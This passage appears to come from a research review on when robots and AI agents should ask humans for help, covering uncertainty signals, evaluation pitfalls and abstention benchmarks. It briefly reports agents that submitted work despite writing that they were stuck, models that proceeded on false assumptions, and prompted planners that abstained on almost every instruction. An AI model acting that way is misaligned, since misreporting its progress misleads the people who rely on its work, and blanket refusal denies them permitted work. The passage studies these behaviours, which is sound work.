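Fifty people watched videos of questions chosen only to be revealing, and they correctly identified what the robot was unsure about. Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks in person. They found that questions chosen to be both informative and revealing were easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen for information gain alone, but they saw no significant difference in how well the robot had learned.

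Habibian and colleagues showed the practical benefit with another ten people. In one task, they secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this when they answered the combined questions, but the purely informative questions left them unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned. In a second task, people could stop teaching once they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six of the combined questions, but they answered all twelve informative questions without ever judging the robot ready.

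These results support a remedy for the problem Zhao reported in her early studies, where participants couldn't tell what the robot was unsure about. Habibian and colleagues did not compare their questions with a robot that states its doubt in words, which may be easier. Their formula also needs a separate stopping rule. They prove that the information gain shrinks towards zero as the robot learns, so the questions eventually only show what it knows, while still taking up the person's time.

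### Checking a sensor before asking a person

After a failure, the robot may be able to find the cause in data it already has but hasn't examined. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated failures with known causes and measured how well each sensor revealed them. When the robot couldn't find an object, a simple classifier identified the cause from camera images 91% of the time. When an object slipped from the gripper, the best image classifier reached only 55%, while a classifier that used force readings reached 99%. Image classifiers were bound to do badly on the slips because the simulator doesn't draw what caused them, which was a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface.

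They then calculated when to ask. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The helper names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

so the robot should ask when p is below 0.59. At p = 0.4, acting costs 7.0 and asking costs 5.4. A robot that could diagnose the slip from its force readings with 99% accuracy would expect to pay only 1.1, plus the cost of reading the sensor, so it should normally check the sensor first.

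The six vision-language models they tested did not make these choices well. From camera frames alone, none diagnosed failures better than always guessing the most common cause, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. In three of the six cases tested, the models chose "cannot be determined" 78% to 100% of the time when it was last in the list, but at most 6% of the time when it was first. The models also did not ask less often when the penalty for asking was four times as high. Four of the six did better than guessing the most common cause when given the force readings as a few lines of text. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy and on explicit penalties.

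When the models did ask, their accuracy rose to between 70% and 81%, close to the helper's 80%. But the helper was a script that knew the cause and gave the same kinds of reply however the model worded its question. Pathak and Krishna did not test whether people watching the robot could diagnose the failures. An owner who sees a mug slip, for example, may not know whether it was too heavy or too slippery.

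## Testing whether the robot asks at the right times

To judge whether a robot asks at the right times, a designer needs to know what happens when it stays silent as well as when it asks. The designer can't tell from a record of the robot's requests which tasks it would have completed without help.

### Fixing the test in advance

The designer of the mug robot lists the tasks and changes in conditions for the test before running it, because choosing them afterwards would make it possible to leave out cases where the signal failed. The list might include ordinary mugs, mugs with strange handles, a dim kitchen, a second owner with different habits, and a cracked mug that belongs in the bin.

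The designer also uses separate runs for training, calibration and testing. All the runs with a particular mug belong in the same set, because testing on a mug that was also used for calibration shows little about how the robot handles new ones. The designer chooses the asking threshold from the calibration runs and keeps it fixed during the test. Trying 20 thresholds on the test runs and reporting the best would make the signal look better than it is.

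When a robot asks for help and then succeeds, the designer can't tell whether it needed the answer. The designer can therefore run the test first with asking switched off. The software still records the robot's uncertainty score, but the robot carries on without asking. A supervisor steps in only to prevent damage, and each intervention counts as a failure. The designer then repeats the test with asking switched on.

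Suppose the robot fails in 20 of 100 runs when it never asks for help, and a helper always prevents the failure when asked in time. With the chosen threshold, the robot asks in 30 runs, including 15 that would have failed.

| Rule | Runs with a request | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 80 |
| Ask at random | 30 | 86 on average |
| Ask when the score exceeds the threshold | 30 | 95 |
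| Always ask | 100 | 100 |
| Ask only before failures, with hindsight | 20 | 100 |

Random requests prevent six failures, so the signal accounts for only the other nine. A method that reached 90% success by asking in half the runs would have done no better than asking at random just as often.

The number of failures limits how precisely the test can measure the robot's catch rate. If the robot catches 15 of 20 failures, the rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. Another hundred successful runs would not narrow the interval, because the rate is calculated only from failures.

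### How a useless signal can score well

Each of the common measures can give a good result for a signal that is no help in deciding when to ask.

| Measure | Definition | How a useless signal can score well |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one | It recognises hard tasks but not the runs that fail within a task |
| Calibration error | Average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers | A robot that is right 80% of the time reports 80% for everything |
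| Coverage | Share of prediction sets that contain the right answer | The robot keeps every option |
| Success with help | Share of runs that succeed when the robot may ask | The robot asks constantly and a skilled helper does the work |
| False-alarm rate | Share of successful runs with an alarm | The robot never raises an alarm |
| Warning time | Time between an alarm and the failure | The robot raises an alarm at the start of every run |

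To compute calibration error, the designer sorts the robot's answers into bins by stated confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the robot gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

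AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A robot that reported 51% confidence before every success and 50% before every failure would have a perfect AUROC but poor calibration. Pooling different tasks can inflate a signal's AUROC, as in the LIBERO tests by Keller and colleagues, so a designer should also report AUROC within each task.

An evaluation should report coverage alongside the average size of the prediction sets, and break coverage down by kind of request. If it reports average warning time, it should also give the share of failures that triggered an alarm, because the average excludes missed failures.

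### When most alarms are false

If a robot would fail in 5% of 1,000 runs, a detector that catches 80% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch 40 of the 50 failures. It would also raise false alarms in 95 of the 950 successful runs, so 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

The detector classifies 89.5% of the runs correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 95% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when failures are rare.

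If the robot failed in 46% of runs, as it might on a difficult benchmark, the same detector's share of correct alarms would rise to 87% with no change in its error rates. A designer should therefore recalculate this share for the failure rate expected in use.

If each alarm leads to one question and the answer always prevents the failure, the robot asks 135 questions to prevent 40 failures. That makes 30% acceptable if a failure is more than about 3.4 times as bad as asking a question. This also assumes that people keep answering, but Nanavati and colleagues found that frequent requests made busy people less willing to help.

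### From a score at each moment to an alarm

A neural-network policy produces a new uncertainty score many times a second. Suppose harmless noise pushes the score over the threshold at 1% of steps. If the steps were independent, 98% of successful 400-step runs would contain at least one false alarm. The designer therefore has to combine the scores over time and measure false alarms per run.

Averaging over the whole run can hide a short period of high uncertainty. The table compares two invented runs of 400 steps. In the successful run, the entropy is 1 bit except for one step at 3 bits. In the failed run, it is 0.8 bits except for 70 consecutive steps at 1.8 bits.

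| Run | Average (bits) | Highest single step (bits) | Highest 70-step average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 1.01 | 3.0 | 1.03 |
| Failed | 0.98 | 1.8 | 1.80 |

The failed run ranks as more uncertain only when the runs are compared by their highest 70-step average. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* on OpenVLA, a VLA that chooses each of seven action values from 256 bins. They computed the entropy of each choice, averaged it over the seven values at each step, and took the run's highest sliding-window average. They set the threshold on half of the simulated LIBERO runs and tested it on the other half.

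The full method adds two sets of weights. One changes how much the entropy counts when a movement reverses direction, and the other weights each of the seven action values separately. The table gives the AUROC on the test half.

| LIBERO tasks | Average over the run | Highest window | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 |
| Different objects | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
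| Different goals | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Ten long tasks | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 |

The window alone helped on all four sets of tasks. Taking the highest single value did worse than averaging over the run, because successful runs also have brief spikes. On the long tasks, windows of 50 to 90 steps (about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds) worked best.

The evidence for the direction weights is weaker. Tang and colleagues introduced them because they regard jerky reversals as a sign of trouble. But on the object and goal tasks, the automatic tuning gave entropy a weight of only 0.05 during reversals, compared with 0.95 at other moments.

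Alarms could also be inaccurate despite a good AUROC. On the object tasks, the full method classified 69.2% of test runs correctly. OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of all its runs on those tasks, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

Run length may also affect the comparison, because a longer run has more windows and so tends to have a higher maximum uncertainty score. If successful runs stop on completion while failed ones continue to a time limit, a detector can partly separate them by length. Comparing runs after the same elapsed time removes this advantage.

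Averaging over a window also delays the alarm. In the invented failed run, the 70-step average reaches the 1.3-bit threshold 35 steps after the entropy rises. At 20 steps a second, that is 1.75 seconds, which may be too long if the robot is about to let go of a mug.

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, used the rise in uncertainty instead of its level. LM-X is a VLA trained on more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts. Along with each movement, it predicts a variance, which represents how far its output typically differs from the recorded movements. They average this over the action values to get an uncertainty U_t and raise an alarm when

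U_t − U_{t−1} > threshold

for three steps in a row. They chose the threshold so that 10% of successful validation runs would trigger an alarm.

They then recorded ten failures in each of seven tasks on real robots. On average, the alarm came 1.54 seconds before the failure began, with task averages from 1.39 to 1.85 seconds. A version with the same design but no large-scale pretraining gave 0.93 seconds of warning. They don't report the share of failures that triggered an alarm in their main results, so a designer cannot calculate how many alarms would be right.

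A warning of 1.5 seconds may let a robot stop itself, but few people could look up, understand the scene and take over in that time. Lou and colleagues did not use the signal to trigger a recovery, and left that to future work.

An alarm on rising uncertainty can also miss gradual drift. With a threshold of 0.05, uncertainty that grows by 0.01 at every step can rise by 1 over 100 steps without triggering an alarm. In one illustrated part-insertion run, warnings appeared while the robot aimed and again as it began to insert the part, although the part went in. A test that scores whole runs would count such warnings as false alarms, even if the robot was least reliable at those moments.

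### Benchmarks for declining and asking

Other tests give a model a request that it cannot properly fulfil and check whether it abstains (withholds an answer or action). *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about indoor scenes. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions for a robot arm. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents that can ask for missing information.

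| Benchmark | Contents | Best published result | Physical robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1,636 questions that call for abstention and 1,636 answerable ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 42.8% of the former; people on 91.2% | No, scanned indoor scenes |
| Yeke and colleagues | 6,069 instructions about 1,250 images, all calling for abstention | Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 39.0%; the robot planner Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 on 16.5% | No, still images from robot datasets |
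| Trinh and colleagues | 150 programming and 150 database tasks, each with three to five information gaps | Claude Opus 4.6 solved 9.4% and 39.3%, against 69.1% and 90.7% with full information | No robot |

Asking a model to be cautious raises its abstention rate, but it may also make the model refuse reasonable requests. Yeke and colleagues added an abstention policy and examples to a robot planner's prompt, and the planner's abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 93.6%. A planner that refused everything would score 100%, so this result doesn't show whether the planner got better at choosing when to abstain.

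Wu and colleagues included answerable questions in their test, which made it possible to check whether a model abstained at the right times or just more often. A short prompt raised one model's abstention rate on the unanswerable questions from 28.6% to 75.9%. But the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and its answer score on ordinary questions fell from 63.3% to 45.9%. With a more detailed prompt, an agent that explored the scene abstained on 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but its overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain was 49.7%, about what it would get by always abstaining.

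The models had particular trouble with ambiguous references. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 86.3% of questions whose answer was unavailable, but on only 4.4% of those where several objects fitted the description. Six models in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* averaged 41.3% on instructions that named a missing object and 2.6% on ones that could refer to several.

Some responses counted as failures would be sensible in a kitchen. GPT-5.4's most common fault was picking one of several possible targets, but that is fine if the owner doesn't care which wooden block they get. It also offered to search for objects that were not in the picture, which a real robot might find in a drawer.

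The wording of a test's questions can also reveal the answers. Fine-tuning one model on the benchmark's questions raised its accuracy in deciding when to abstain from 59.6% to 86.5%, but a small text classifier that never saw an image reached 84.9%. Designers can check for this problem by removing the camera images. If performance barely drops, the detector may be reacting to phrases instead of the scene.

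HiL-Bench comes closer to testing the timing of questions, because most gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and only 11% when it had only the task description. A language model plays the human helper and reveals a stored answer when the agent asks about a gap.

The benchmark scores questions by

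Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of questions that target a real gap and R is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the database tasks, 57.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the best on the programming tasks, 41.1%.

GPT models seldom asked questions and proceeded on false assumptions, while Claude sometimes wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and some of the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

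These results go out of date quickly. In June 2026, the highest score on the public leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* was 27.67%. By October, Scale Labs listed 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra. The low scores in the other two benchmarks also come from older models. The June HiL-Bench scores match the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, and the October ones probably use the same measure, but a household robot handling fragile objects rarely gets three attempts.

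HiL-Bench included a task only if reference models almost always failed without the missing information and at least one model succeeded in most cases when given it. Robot testers can apply the same checks to a mug test by confirming that the robot usually fails without help and that the planned answer lets it succeed.

### Signs of a bad signal

Averages can hide a fault that is obvious in individual runs, so the designer should read through the failures with the lowest uncertainty scores and the successes with the highest.

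| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Confident failures | The right answer is missing from the hypothesis space, the assumed β is too high, or all the networks share an error | Add the missing answer, lower β, or test how surprising the person's actions are |
| Questions on easy cases | The score rises with acceptable variety or harmless novelty, or the threshold is too low | Ask people whether they would have accepted the alternative |
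| Silence after a change of user | Nothing the robot observes has changed, or the threshold still reflects the previous user | Plot the score and the error rate from the new user's first request |
| A request too late to help | The time window is too long, or the problem becomes visible only on contact | Compare the warning time with the time a real helper needs |

A robot can stay silent with a new owner for different reasons. If its uncertainty score doesn't change, lowering the threshold for asking will mainly add questions for everyone. The robot needs the new owner's corrections instead. If the score rises but stays below the threshold, recalibrating with the new owner's answers may be enough.

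Late requests are worth testing with people who are busy with another task, because an experimenter waiting beside the robot will respond unusually fast. If the helper needs ten seconds to respond and the robot asks two seconds before its gripper opens, the robot has to stop and hold the mug until the answer arrives.
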